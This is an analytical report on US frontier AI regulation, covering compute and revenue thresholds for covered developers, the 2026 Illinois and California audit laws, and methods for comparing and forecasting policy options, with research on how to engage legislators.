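A law that requires frontier developers to undergo an annual audit can define them by computing power, by revenue or by both. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, gives the case for computing power. For a given type of model, it correlates strongly with capability, and officials can define, measure and verify it fairly easily. A computing threshold also spares small developers, because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. As a rough check, a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second needs about 69 million hours for 10²⁶ operations, which at $2 an hour comes to about $140 million.

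The table applies three versions of the duty to four invented developers.

| Developer | Largest training run (operations) | Annual revenue | Compute threshold: over 10²⁶ | Revenue threshold: over $500 million | Both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | 5 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up with rich investors | 2 × 10²⁶ | $40 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
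| Bank that trains small models for its own use | 10²² | $8 billion | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Efficient newcomer | 2 × 10²⁵ | $200 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A revenue threshold alone would waste auditors' time and provoke needless political opposition, because it would cover banks, retailers and car makers that pose no catastrophic risk but have lobbyists to fight it. Using both thresholds would provoke the least opposition. If an audit cost $2 million (also an invented figure), it would take 0.01 per cent of the established company's revenue but 5 per cent of the start-up's. This difference is the usual argument for exempting start-ups.

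But the start-up has trained a model on the same scale as the established company's, and low revenue does not make that model safer. A developer can build a dangerous system before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. A threshold based on last year's revenue also leaves out a company whose sales have only just risen sharply.

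California, New York and Illinois use both numbers, in two tiers. As Latham & Watkins explain, any developer of a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train must publish basic information about it and report incidents. The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a rich company from avoiding these duties by placing its models in a subsidiary without sales. The start-up in the table would therefore have to report incidents in all three states, but it would not need an audit even in Illinois, the only one of the three that requires audits of large developers.

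### How a compute threshold ages

Lawmakers use 10²⁶ operations as a stand-in for a level of capability, but the computing power needed to reach any given level falls as developers find better algorithms and data. If it falls threefold a year, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations takes a ninth as many two years later, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵. By then the efficient newcomer, with its run of 2 × 10²⁵, could have built a model more capable than those that prompted the law, yet it would have no duties under it. Even if chips had become no cheaper, the cost of matching those earlier models would have fallen from $140 million to about $15 million.

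A threefold yearly fall in the computing power needed is close to the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), a study of models from 2012 to 2023 by researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The 95 per cent confidence interval was roughly 5 to 14 months. This means the requirement fell 2.8-fold each year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. In January 2025, Dario Amodei guessed that the yearly fall was about fourfold. Over two years, Epoch's interval puts the new requirement between 3.6 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations. These figures are all based on how well models predict text, and nobody knows whether the computing power needed for dangerous abilities falls at the same rate.

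A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time because developers keep spending more on training. Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028. A threshold that covered a few companies at first can therefore come to cover dozens, most of them well behind the frontier, while missing equally capable models that were trained with less compute. Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run. They expected it to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep costs and opposition fairly constant, but it would miss more of the capable models, because a possibly dangerous model would drop out of coverage as the largest runs grew, even though it was as capable as before.

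*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that compute thresholds suited a period when developers improved models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first phase of training. Regulators could track the chips and energy used, and could roughly predict what a larger run would produce. Developers now also get large gains from later training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Illinois counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are both later training, towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but its definition does not mention the computing power a model uses to answer.

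The Center for Data Innovation proposes that Congress direct a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to write and update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Such a definition would not become outdated in the same way. However, developers would know whether the law covered a model only after testing it, which would give them a reason to test less thoroughly. Requiring a capability test for models above a low compute threshold, and imposing stricter requirements on those that show dangerous capabilities, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

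### Regulating companies or regulating models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that laws on frontier AI cover large developers as companies, instead of particular models or their uses. A law could, for instance, cover any company whose annual spending on AI research exceeds a set amount. This threshold does not depend on how much capability a given amount of computing power produces.

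Much of the danger also depends on a company's decisions, such as how it guards the weights of an unreleased model, how it isolates a test and whether engineers can raise safety concerns without losing their jobs. Company-wide duties would apply to internal tests like the one that led to the July break-in. They may also be cheaper, because a firm with ten models would need only one safety programme.

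However, some risks stay with a model no matter who runs it. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model, and the developer's size no longer matters. A government also has to specify which model it wants to license or suspend. And a company-wide rule, like the combination of thresholds, doesn't cover the efficient newcomer.

The effect of limiting rules to large companies depends on how long those companies stay ahead of smaller ones. If small firms can reproduce a dangerous capability two years after the large ones, the rules delay the risk by about two years. That may give other people enough time to prepare, for example by patching software, and the large companies would be the first to encounter a new danger anyway. But if there is no defence against the capability, the rules would only delay the risk.

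Existing state laws regulate both the company and its models. In Illinois, for example, a large developer must publish a safety framework for the company and send the state quarterly summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must also publish a report on each new model before releasing it.

### The audit laws of 2026

SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July, is the first US law to require large AI developers to undergo audits. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of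 the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

According to the Daily Herald, lawmakers moved the act's start from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens cannot sue under it, which leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. The delay and the bar on private suits lowered the cost to companies. Lawmakers also lowered the cost to taxpayers by making the developers pay fees to cover administration.

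The weaker parts of the act are its standard and the choice of auditor. The auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, which includes following a framework that the developer wrote, so a company that follows a weak framework could pass. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that no law or current proposal requires safety practices to be adequate to the risk. It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

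The act requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Hardly any such standards exist yet for frontier AI. Latham & Watkins also expect a shortage of auditors, because accounting firms may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Each developer also picks and pays its own auditor, as did the Gujarat plants whose auditors misreported. The attorney general can easily notice a missing audit, because the developer has to publish the report, but a superficial audit could go unnoticed for years.

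California began with the auditors in SB 813, which requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks (final text, GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's criteria is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a company benefits from an audit only if it expects to face such a suit.

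The January version of the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). A California Assembly committee paper on an earlier version describes minimum standards for compliance with state law and more demanding ones for safety. The final law has neither the commission nor the two sets of standards. A Senate committee passed the bill by 5 votes to 2 in January, and the full Senate approved the final text by 37 to 0 in August. A committee vote and a full Senate vote are not strictly comparable, but the change is what one would expect after such cuts. The law does require the agency to keep revising its criteria as technology changes. Companies had little reason to resist this open-ended power in a framework that the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls voluntary.

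A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the people who carry out audits. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of compliance with California's AI rules must first join a state register. An earlier version failed in 2025. The state expected it to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The Business Software Alliance (2025), the software industry's main lobby group, wrote to the committee to oppose the bill, and the committee held it back two weeks later, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

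The successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that, before it passed, lawmakers delayed its start from 2027 to 2029 and removed two bans. Auditors would have been barred from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months, and from taking a job there in the 12 months after the audit. Instead, they may not seek work with the company during the audit, and they must decline an audit if they have an interest that "would reasonably be expected to impair" their independence. This new test is more flexible for auditors but harder to enforce, because it requires an investigation and a judgement, whereas anyone can check a 12-month ban against an employment record.

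Illinois's first audits are due a year before California's register becomes compulsory, but Congress may intervene before either date. The FRONTIER Act would bar new state requirements for third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The principle of outside audits is no longer very controversial. Six large technology companies accepted it in September in a non-binding accord with the White House, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

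The remaining disputes came up at a debate in Washington on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads an industry association, said lawmakers had to define what an audit would measure and against which standards. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said his colleagues were considering whether to make audits compulsory and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors. They want to do this without expanding government, but the Gujarat experiment suggests they may have to accept some expansion, because somebody other than the company has to assign the auditors, hold the money for their fees and check their work.

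## How policy options are compared

Multiplying a proposal's effect on risk by its chance of success, as in the earlier sum for a licence and a reporting duty, does not show where the proposal is likely to fail. A more useful formula splits that chance into three:

expected risk reduction = chance of adoption × chance that an agency carries the law out, if adopted × chance that it lasts, if adopted and carried out × effect, if all three hold

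The effect is the percentage by which a working law would cut the risk. The table applies the formula to a licensing law and a transparency law for frontier developers, with a new set of invented numbers.

| | Licensing | Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption | 5% | 50% |
| Chance that an agency carries it out | 50% | 70% |
| Chance that it lasts | 50% | 70% |
| Effect if all three hold | 10% | 1% |
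| Expected risk reduction | 0.125% | 0.245% |

A working licensing law would reduce the risk ten times as much as a working transparency law, but the transparency law has almost twice the expected value because it is much more likely to be adopted. Licensing would have the higher expected value if its chance of adoption were above 9.8 per cent, and few people can reliably tell a 5 per cent chance from a 10 per cent one. Licensing would also rank higher if transparency cut the risk by only half a per cent.

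Each factor depends on the ones before it. For example, a licensing law is most likely to pass after a disaster, when the public would also want strict enforcement. If the law passes, an agency could therefore be much more likely to carry it out than it would be under current politics. But the law could also pass because companies had won exemptions, in which case its effect would be well below 10 per cent. An analyst who estimates each factor separately under today's conditions will miss both possibilities.

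The formula omits both the cost of a policy and the harm it could do if it fails. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that licensing passes in a form that shields a few careless incumbents from competition and raises the risk by 1 percentage point. The expected risk reduction from licensing then falls by 0.1 percentage points, from 0.125 to 0.025.

The formula also treats the two laws as unrelated. Incident reports under a transparency law might persuade legislators to require licences. If this raised licensing's chance of adoption from 5 to 9 per cent, the transparency law would be worth another 0.05 points (0.5 × 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 10). If legislators decided that they had already dealt with AI, and licensing's chance fell to 1 per cent, the transparency law would lose the same amount. With these numbers neither effect changes the ranking, because licensing has so little chance of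 adoption. Both effects would matter much more if licensing were much more likely to pass.

### Forecasting whether a bill will pass

The chance of adoption is the easiest factor to check against a record. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-BENCH*, identified 558 AI-related bills in the US Congress since 2015, of which 14 (2.5 per cent) had become law, although some were still pending. State legislatures pass a larger share. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12 per cent, using data from July of that year (*$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws*, 2025).

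Le and colleagues tested whether a language model could improve on such base rates. They gave it the name and summary of each measure, removed any words that revealed the outcome, and asked whether the measure had passed. All the measures dated from 2024 or later. They scored the forecasts by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of adopted measures and the share of failed measures that were forecast correctly. A forecaster who always predicts failure scores 0.5, despite being right about 97 per cent of the time in Congress.

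The model scored 0.80 when given only the bill, while a simple rule based only on where the bill was introduced scored 0.86. Adding a dated list of earlier events, which shows the bill's political circumstances, raised the model's score to 0.89. Most of the model's apparent skill could therefore come from differences in how often legislatures pass bills, and the content of a bill added little that this test could detect.

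A score of 0.89 is also less useful than it sounds when few bills pass. Suppose the model is right about 89 per cent of the bills that pass and 89 per cent of those that fail. Of 1,000 federal AI bills, 25 would pass. The model would correctly predict passage for about 22 of them and wrongly predict it for about 107 of the other 975. A bill predicted to pass would therefore have about a 17 per cent chance of passing, and a bill predicted to fail about a 0.3 per cent chance. That difference is still informative, and in the worked example a 17 per cent chance would put licensing well ahead of transparency. But the calculation assumes that the model is as accurate for Congress as for a mixed set of jurisdictions, which Le and colleagues have not shown.

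They also had trouble making sure the model did not already know the answers from its training data. Recent measures are the safest to test, but a bill counts as failed only once its legislature adjourns, which can take two years. They found only three failed measures recent enough for a test free of this problem, so they left that test out of their main results. Instead, they recorded 68 forecasts about pending measures, to be scored after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Those forecasts will be better evidence than anything in the paper so far.

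Policies counted as "adopted" can also differ greatly from what was proposed. California's SB 813 passed after losing its commission and its safety standards, so a forecaster who had predicted passage of the January version would have been right that the bill would pass but wrong about what it would contain. Multiplying the probability of passage by the effect of the original text overstates the bill's expected effect.

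Advocates also want to know how companies and agencies will respond to a bill. Le and colleagues had models predict which of 34 kinds of stakeholder a measure would affect, and whether it would help or harm them. They graded the predictions by F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found, and runs from 0 to 1. Without extra training, a model that considered all the stakeholders together scored 0.39 on who would be affected and 0.77 on whether the effect was good or bad. When AI agents each played one stakeholder, the score on good or bad effects fell to 0.65. Three rounds of discussion among the agents raised it to 0.70.

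The simulated negotiations are harder to trust. Le and colleagues had 13 agents play the parties to the 2022 American chip export controls. The agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese parties. When the instructions required each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. The results depended heavily on the instructions, and the main scores do not cover the actions that the agents predicted. An advocate could use such a simulation to find objections she had overlooked, but not to estimate how likely a company is to fight.

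An analyst can use the record of similar laws to estimate how likely an agency is to carry out a law and how likely the law is to last, but frontier AI laws are too new to have much of a record.

### Asking experts about the effect

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so researchers can't compare how often catastrophes happen in countries with and without AI licensing. Instead, they have asked experts what they think would help. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts about 50 practices for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Nearly all agreed that the companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit their models. However, experts may support a practice without thinking that it would reduce the risk by much.

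*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of specialists on 27 measures that AI developers could take. Of the 303 specialists invited, 76 replied. They rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety such as biological weapons, and harmful discrimination. The table gives the range of agreement across the four risks for some of the measures.

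| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audit of a model before release | 62–87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Red lines, set by a third party, that halt development or release | 51–78% |

When respondents had to pick the ten measures that would work best together, almost two-thirds included outside audits. At least 91 per cent thought each of the 27 measures was technically feasible.

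These results seem to favour transparency over stricter rules, but they don't measure how large any effect would be. Two experts can both tick "agree" even if one thinks incident reporting would cut a risk by 1 per cent and the other thinks it would cut it by 20 per cent. A measure with a small but certain benefit can therefore outrank one that might achieve far more. The survey also didn't list a licensing regime, so it cannot settle the choice in the worked example.

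Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that developers carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw them. In the formula, this sets the chances of adoption and proper implementation to 100 per cent, so the ranking compares measures only by their effect. This is a sensible way to isolate one factor, but the ranking is not a list of what governments should do first, because priorities also depend on how likely each measure is to be adopted and properly implemented.

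The sample is also a problem, because about 80 per cent of respondents worked in universities or non-profit organisations and only 8 per cent worked in industry, compared with 17 per cent of those invited. People who share a background tend to make the same mistakes, and adding more of them does little to correct this. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of r, the average of n experts is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the average of 76 experts is as accurate as that of about 3.2 independent ones, and 272 experts only raise this to about 3.3.

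Researchers use Delphi studies to try to improve expert judgements. Respondents answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, first if governments and companies added no further safeguards, and then if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

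The average probability for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent. For weapons and cyberattacks it fell from 21 to 12 per cent, and for harm from competitive races between developers or states from 16.6 to 7 per cent. These estimated effects are large, with a relative cut of about 44 per cent for dangerous capabilities.

Putting that 44 per cent into the formula would be a mistake, though, because nobody knows which policy it applies to. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the safeguards short to avoid steering the answers, and they acknowledge that respondents may have imagined different packages. One expert may have had an international treaty in mind and another a few company policies.

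The probabilities are also hard to interpret. In this study a catastrophe means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or some comparable intangible harm, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage. Treating a million deaths as equivalent to $100 billion in losses values a life at $100,000, while US agencies use a figure of around $13 million. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels of their scale may not match across kinds of harm. Someone who reads only that an expert panel puts the chance of catastrophe at 12 per cent will probably assume that this means mass deaths.

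Even with safeguards, each of the 24 risks had an estimated chance of catastrophe of at least 5 per cent. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 71 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated and the study did not ask about their combined probability. Since no estimate fell below 5 per cent, the question format probably inflated the lower ones. People who have to spread probability over a fixed set of categories tend to assign some to each, even those they consider very unlikely.

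Some researchers use the method to find out where experts disagree. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a "Policy Delphi" with 29 European AI experts. The first round was meant to identify the most disputed questions, which included how to write regulation that does not go out of date and whether Europe needs an industrial policy for AI. A list of disputes is harder to quote than an average, but an advocate can learn from it which of her assumptions a well-informed opponent will attack. Few of the respondents came from industry, so the study probably missed some of those objections.

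### Adding up costs and benefits

Cost-benefit analysis puts a money value on everything that a policy changes, gives less weight to effects in the distant future, and compares the totals. Unlike the formula, it weighs a reduction in risk against the cost of achieving it.

For a rare catastrophe, analysts often work backwards and ask how much a policy would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten developers each pay $2 million a year for an audit and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The audits are worth their cost if they cut the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 50,000. This framing helps because many people who could not say how much audits reduce the risk would still guess that the reduction is larger than that. But no evidence could distinguish a cut of 1 in 50,000 from a cut of 1 in 5 million,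 and the smaller cut would not justify the cost.

The best-known dollar estimate in the American debate is that preemption, in which federal law overrides state AI laws, would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, made the estimate in November 2025. CFO Dive, a trade publication, reported the figure and noted that CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google.

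Wagener's smaller item is a $39 billion saving on government contracts. He expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. He assumes that AI tools make workers 15 per cent more productive and that uniform rules would raise the use of AI in the firms providing them by 20 per cent. Twenty per cent of 15 per cent is 3 per cent, and 3 per cent of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

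The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would raise US economic output by 1.5 per cent by 2035, which Wagener puts at about $660 billion. The government collects about 17.3 per cent of output in tax, so it would receive another $114 billion in 2035 and smaller amounts in the years before.

The problem is that Wagener treats the economy with Penn Wharton's whole gain in output as the one "with federal preemption" and an official baseline as the one without preemption. In effect, he assumes that AI will add nothing to output for ten years unless Congress displaces state laws. His own calculation for contracts assumes only that preemption raises the use of AI by a fifth. If preemption also added a fifth to the gain in output, the extra tax would be about $112 billion, and the total would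 fall from $600 billion to about $151 billion. If it added a twentieth, the extra tax would be $28 billion.

Wagener's earlier estimate, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (May 2025), was less than half as large.

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from AI tools | 25% | 15% |
| Extra use of AI thanks to preemption | 20% | 20% |
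| Saving on contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Gain in output | $120 billion every year | Rises to $659 billion in 2035 |
| Extra tax over ten years | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | Up to $269 billion | About $600 billion |

The total more than doubled even though Wagener had become less optimistic about the tools. Nearly all of the change comes from how he modelled economic growth. In May he started from a forecast that AI would add 0.4 percentage points to growth each year, but counted the same $120 billion in every year. Extra growth builds up, so the second year's gain should be about twice the first year's. If he had let it build up, the gains over ten years would have been $6.6 trillion in output and about $1.1 trillion in tax. How the growth forecast is read can therefore make the tax figure more than five times as large, and readers can't tell from the total which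 reading was used.

Both estimates also leave out any benefits of the state laws. If Illinois's audits prevent a costly incident, losing those audits is a cost of preemption and should be counted. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, not on an independent estimate. That criticism is fair, but independence alone would not fix the problem. An estimate by a safety group would have the same fault if it credited one law with preventing every possible AI disaster.

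The list of assumptions is the useful part of such an analysis. Wagener published his arithmetic, so anyone can find the step that produces most of the $600 billion. A legislator given a figure like this should ask what would happen without the policy, because the largest errors tend to be in that part of the estimate.

### Scoring bills against criteria

Many effects of a policy have no obvious price, so analysts often score options against several criteria instead. They give each criterion a weight and add up the weighted scores. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, built a tool that does this automatically for AI policies. It scores a text on five themes: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy.

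Each theme has its own list of weighted items, 31 in all. In safety and security, for example, testing requirements count for 25 per cent, incident reporting for 15 and whistleblower protection for 10. Carvão and colleagues interviewed 24 experts about the themes and items. The experts found the numerical weights too abstract to criticise, so the researchers based the weights on the interviews, how often each subject came up in existing policies, and their own judgement.

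The tool cuts a policy into overlapping 200-word passages. A language model converts each passage, and the definition of each item, into a long list of numbers (a vector) that represents its meaning. The tool measures how closely each passage's vector points in the same direction as each item's vector, and keeps the best-matching passage for each item. A theme's score, from 0 to 100, is the weighted average of these matches.

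In one of several checks on the tool, Carvão and colleagues scored 91 well-known policies that they had sorted into the five themes by hand, and 73 scored highest on their own theme. This is a fairly weak test because the same policies had helped shape the items. Most of the 18 that did not score highest on their own theme were safety policies. As a group, the 20 safety policies scored slightly higher on national security (54.7) than on safety (53.3), because the items for both themes cover cybersecurity.

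They then ran the tool on 883 further documents, most of which had not been used to build it. The tool assigned roughly the same shares of documents to antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy as two commercial language models did, but it distinguished safety from national security differently.

In the last check, six commercial models scored policies against the same items, and their scores differed widely from the tool's. The tool gave the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, 50 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave it 100 and 2.5, and xAI's Grok 4.1 gave it 100 and 0. Carvão and colleagues conclude that the commercial models reduce a law to its main subject, while their tool also picks up secondary provisions. But most of the tool's scores for individual items fall between 40 and 65, so it may instead be detecting some resemblance between any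 two texts about regulation. The researchers acknowledge that their method may compress the scores, and there is no outside standard for judging which set is right.

The tool's main limitation for comparing policies is that it measures what a text is about, not whether a provision requires something, forbids it or grants an exemption from it. A bill that excused all developers from safety testing could therefore score well on testing. Carvão and colleagues state that the scores show relevance, not effectiveness, so the scores cannot be used for any factor in the formula. A legislative aide could still use them to decide which bills to read first.

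They are equally open about the value judgements in the weights. Suppose one bill scores 80 on testing and 20 on whistleblower protection, and another scores 40 and 90. The tool weights testing at 25 per cent and whistleblower protection at 10 per cent, so these two items contribute 22 points to the first bill and 19 to the second. If both items counted for 17.5 per cent, they would contribute 17.5 and about 23 points, and the second bill would score higher on them even though neither bill had changed. Published rankings seldom include such a calculation, so readers may mistake a preference for testing over whistleblower protection for a finding about the bills.

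The choice of criteria can matter even more than the weights. If benefits to patients or schoolchildren are not among the criteria, for example, an option loses no points for sacrificing them. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, examined the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, which set out six problems for the law to solve. By his reading, only one concerned the risk of missing out on AI's benefits, and the Commission treated it mainly as a matter of European competitiveness.

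### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Carvão and colleagues note that standard policy analysis assumes well-defined problems and stable models of cause and effect, and that AI changes too fast for either assumption to hold. Analysts speak of deep uncertainty when the people involved in a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how their actions lead to results or how likely different futures are. Under deep uncertainty, an expected value is only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate it.

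Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision-making in the early 2000s. Analysts use a computer model to run a proposed policy through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without deciding how likely each one is. They look for the conditions that the bad results have in common, change the policy to cope with them, and run it again. The aim is to find a policy that does acceptably in most futures, even if it isn't the best policy in any of them.

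RAND tested the method with a water agency in southern California. The agency's existing plan did badly mainly when rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut the supply of imported water, and less rain than expected reached the groundwater. The agency could watch for signs of this combination and plan extra measures for it, such as more efficient water use, without having to agree on how likely it was.

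Options can be compared across futures by regret, which is how much less an option achieves than the best option would have achieved in the same future. The table uses the licensing and transparency example again, changing only licensing's chance of adoption.

| Invented future | Chance that licensing passes | Value of licensing | Value of transparency | Regret: licensing | Regret: transparency |
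|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile government | 2% | 0.05 | 0.245 | 0.195 | 0 |
| As in the first example | 5% | 0.125 | 0.245 | 0.12 | 0 |
| After a major incident | 30% | 0.75 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.505 |

Transparency is the better choice in two of the three futures, but its worst regret is much larger than that of licensing. Someone who wanted to minimize the worst regret would therefore choose licensing, even though transparency scored higher under the formula. A better plan still might be to promote the transparency law now and keep a licensing bill ready for the third future. Robust decision-making tends to produce adaptive plans like this one, which is also consistent with the case for drafting laws before a crisis.

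This reversal depends entirely on the third row. Without that row, transparency has no regret, so whoever picks the futures can largely pick the winner. A large set of futures makes this harder to do on purpose, but the result still depends on which futures are chosen. In water planning, the futures come from a model of rivers and rainfall that engineers have checked against decades of measurements. No comparable model exists for how a licence changes developers' behaviour or the chance of losing control of an AI system. Running an analyst's guesses ten thousand times can usefully show what follows from them, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

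### Asking the public

Some of the disagreement about policies concerns values, and experts have no special authority to decide, for example, how much delay to a useful medical model is acceptable for a given cut in risk, or how many dollars of damage are as bad as a death. In deliberative methods, ordinary people learn about such questions and discuss them before answering. In Fourie's framework for policymakers, participants first agree on rules and procedures, then argue about how an AI system would affect people's capabilities and opportunities, and then choose a response for which somebody is accountable.

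Discussion of this kind takes a lot of time. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), the sociologist Anthis worked with Burke and other colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, to test whether AI agents could take part on people's behalf. They began with 1,000 simulated discussions about rules for swarms of AI agents. Agents representing invented people agreed at the first opportunity every time, because almost any well-written statement satisfied them. The researchers therefore switched to a task with real conflict, in which the group had to divide a fixed AI safety budget among four priorities.

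They then recruited 746 people, who each tried three ways of setting such a budget. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other members of the public. In another, an AI agent interviewed them and spoke for them. In the last, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. Most people preferred to take part themselves and liked the single model least. On average, being represented by an agent closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between taking part and using the single model, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness.

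The comparison with real public deliberation is loose, because even the direct discussion included only one human. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to quality, because people can be content with a budget that does nothing for safety. Anthis and colleagues did not try to measure whether any of the budgets would reduce risk. The method could help set the weights in a scoring exercise, but it could not show how much a licence would reduce risk.

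In almost 6,000 further simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues varied the agents' instructions and measured how close the final budget came to what each represented person had wanted. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their demands in numbers or spoke later. Of the five underlying models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was the most influential and Mistral Large the least. If a government used this method for a real budget, an interest group could gain an advantage by giving its members better instructions for their agents or by paying for a better model. The organisers could limit message length, randomise the speaking order and give everyone the same model, but they would have to find out which instructions work before the interest groups did.

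## What persuades lawmakers and officials

A comparison of policies has an effect only if a lawmaker or official pays attention to it and comes to agree. Sabatier's review found that research seldom achieves this on its own. Political scientists have since run experiments that give information to randomly chosen legislators and withhold it from others. The best-known such experiment on AI measured legislators' interest in the subject, which does not show that they would support a bill.

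### Stories and fact sheets by email

Governments have spent a good deal on task forces and fellowships to give legislators more expertise in AI, on the assumption that legislators need facts most. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested whether stories engage legislators as well as technical information does. In this pre-registered experiment, a think tank that works on AI emailed the offices of all US state legislators, about 7,300 people, in late 2021.

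Each office received one of six emails at random. Some told a story, such as how police wrongly arrested Robert Williams because of facial recognition software, or how competition between the United States and China was growing. Others gave neutral information with a fact sheet. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each of the three types came in two versions, one about economic and geopolitical competition and one about social and ethical effects. All six emails invited the legislator to a webinar on AI that December.

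Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and attendance. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent.

These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many offices responded to the control email. If 50 in 1,000 did (an invented figure), 64 in 1,000 responded to expert information and 67 to a story. With a third of the offices in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of about 14 in 1,000 between two groups, so a gap of 3 could easily be chance. The experiment therefore supports the claim that stories work about as well as expert information at this stage, but not that they work better.

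Schiff and Schiff report that the choice between an economic and an ethical version also made no detectable difference in either party. (Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* describes a later survey of 129 state legislators that examines whether AI is becoming a partisan issue.) Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. This is a problem for advocates, because legislators with the fewest resources probably need outside information most but are the least likely to open it.

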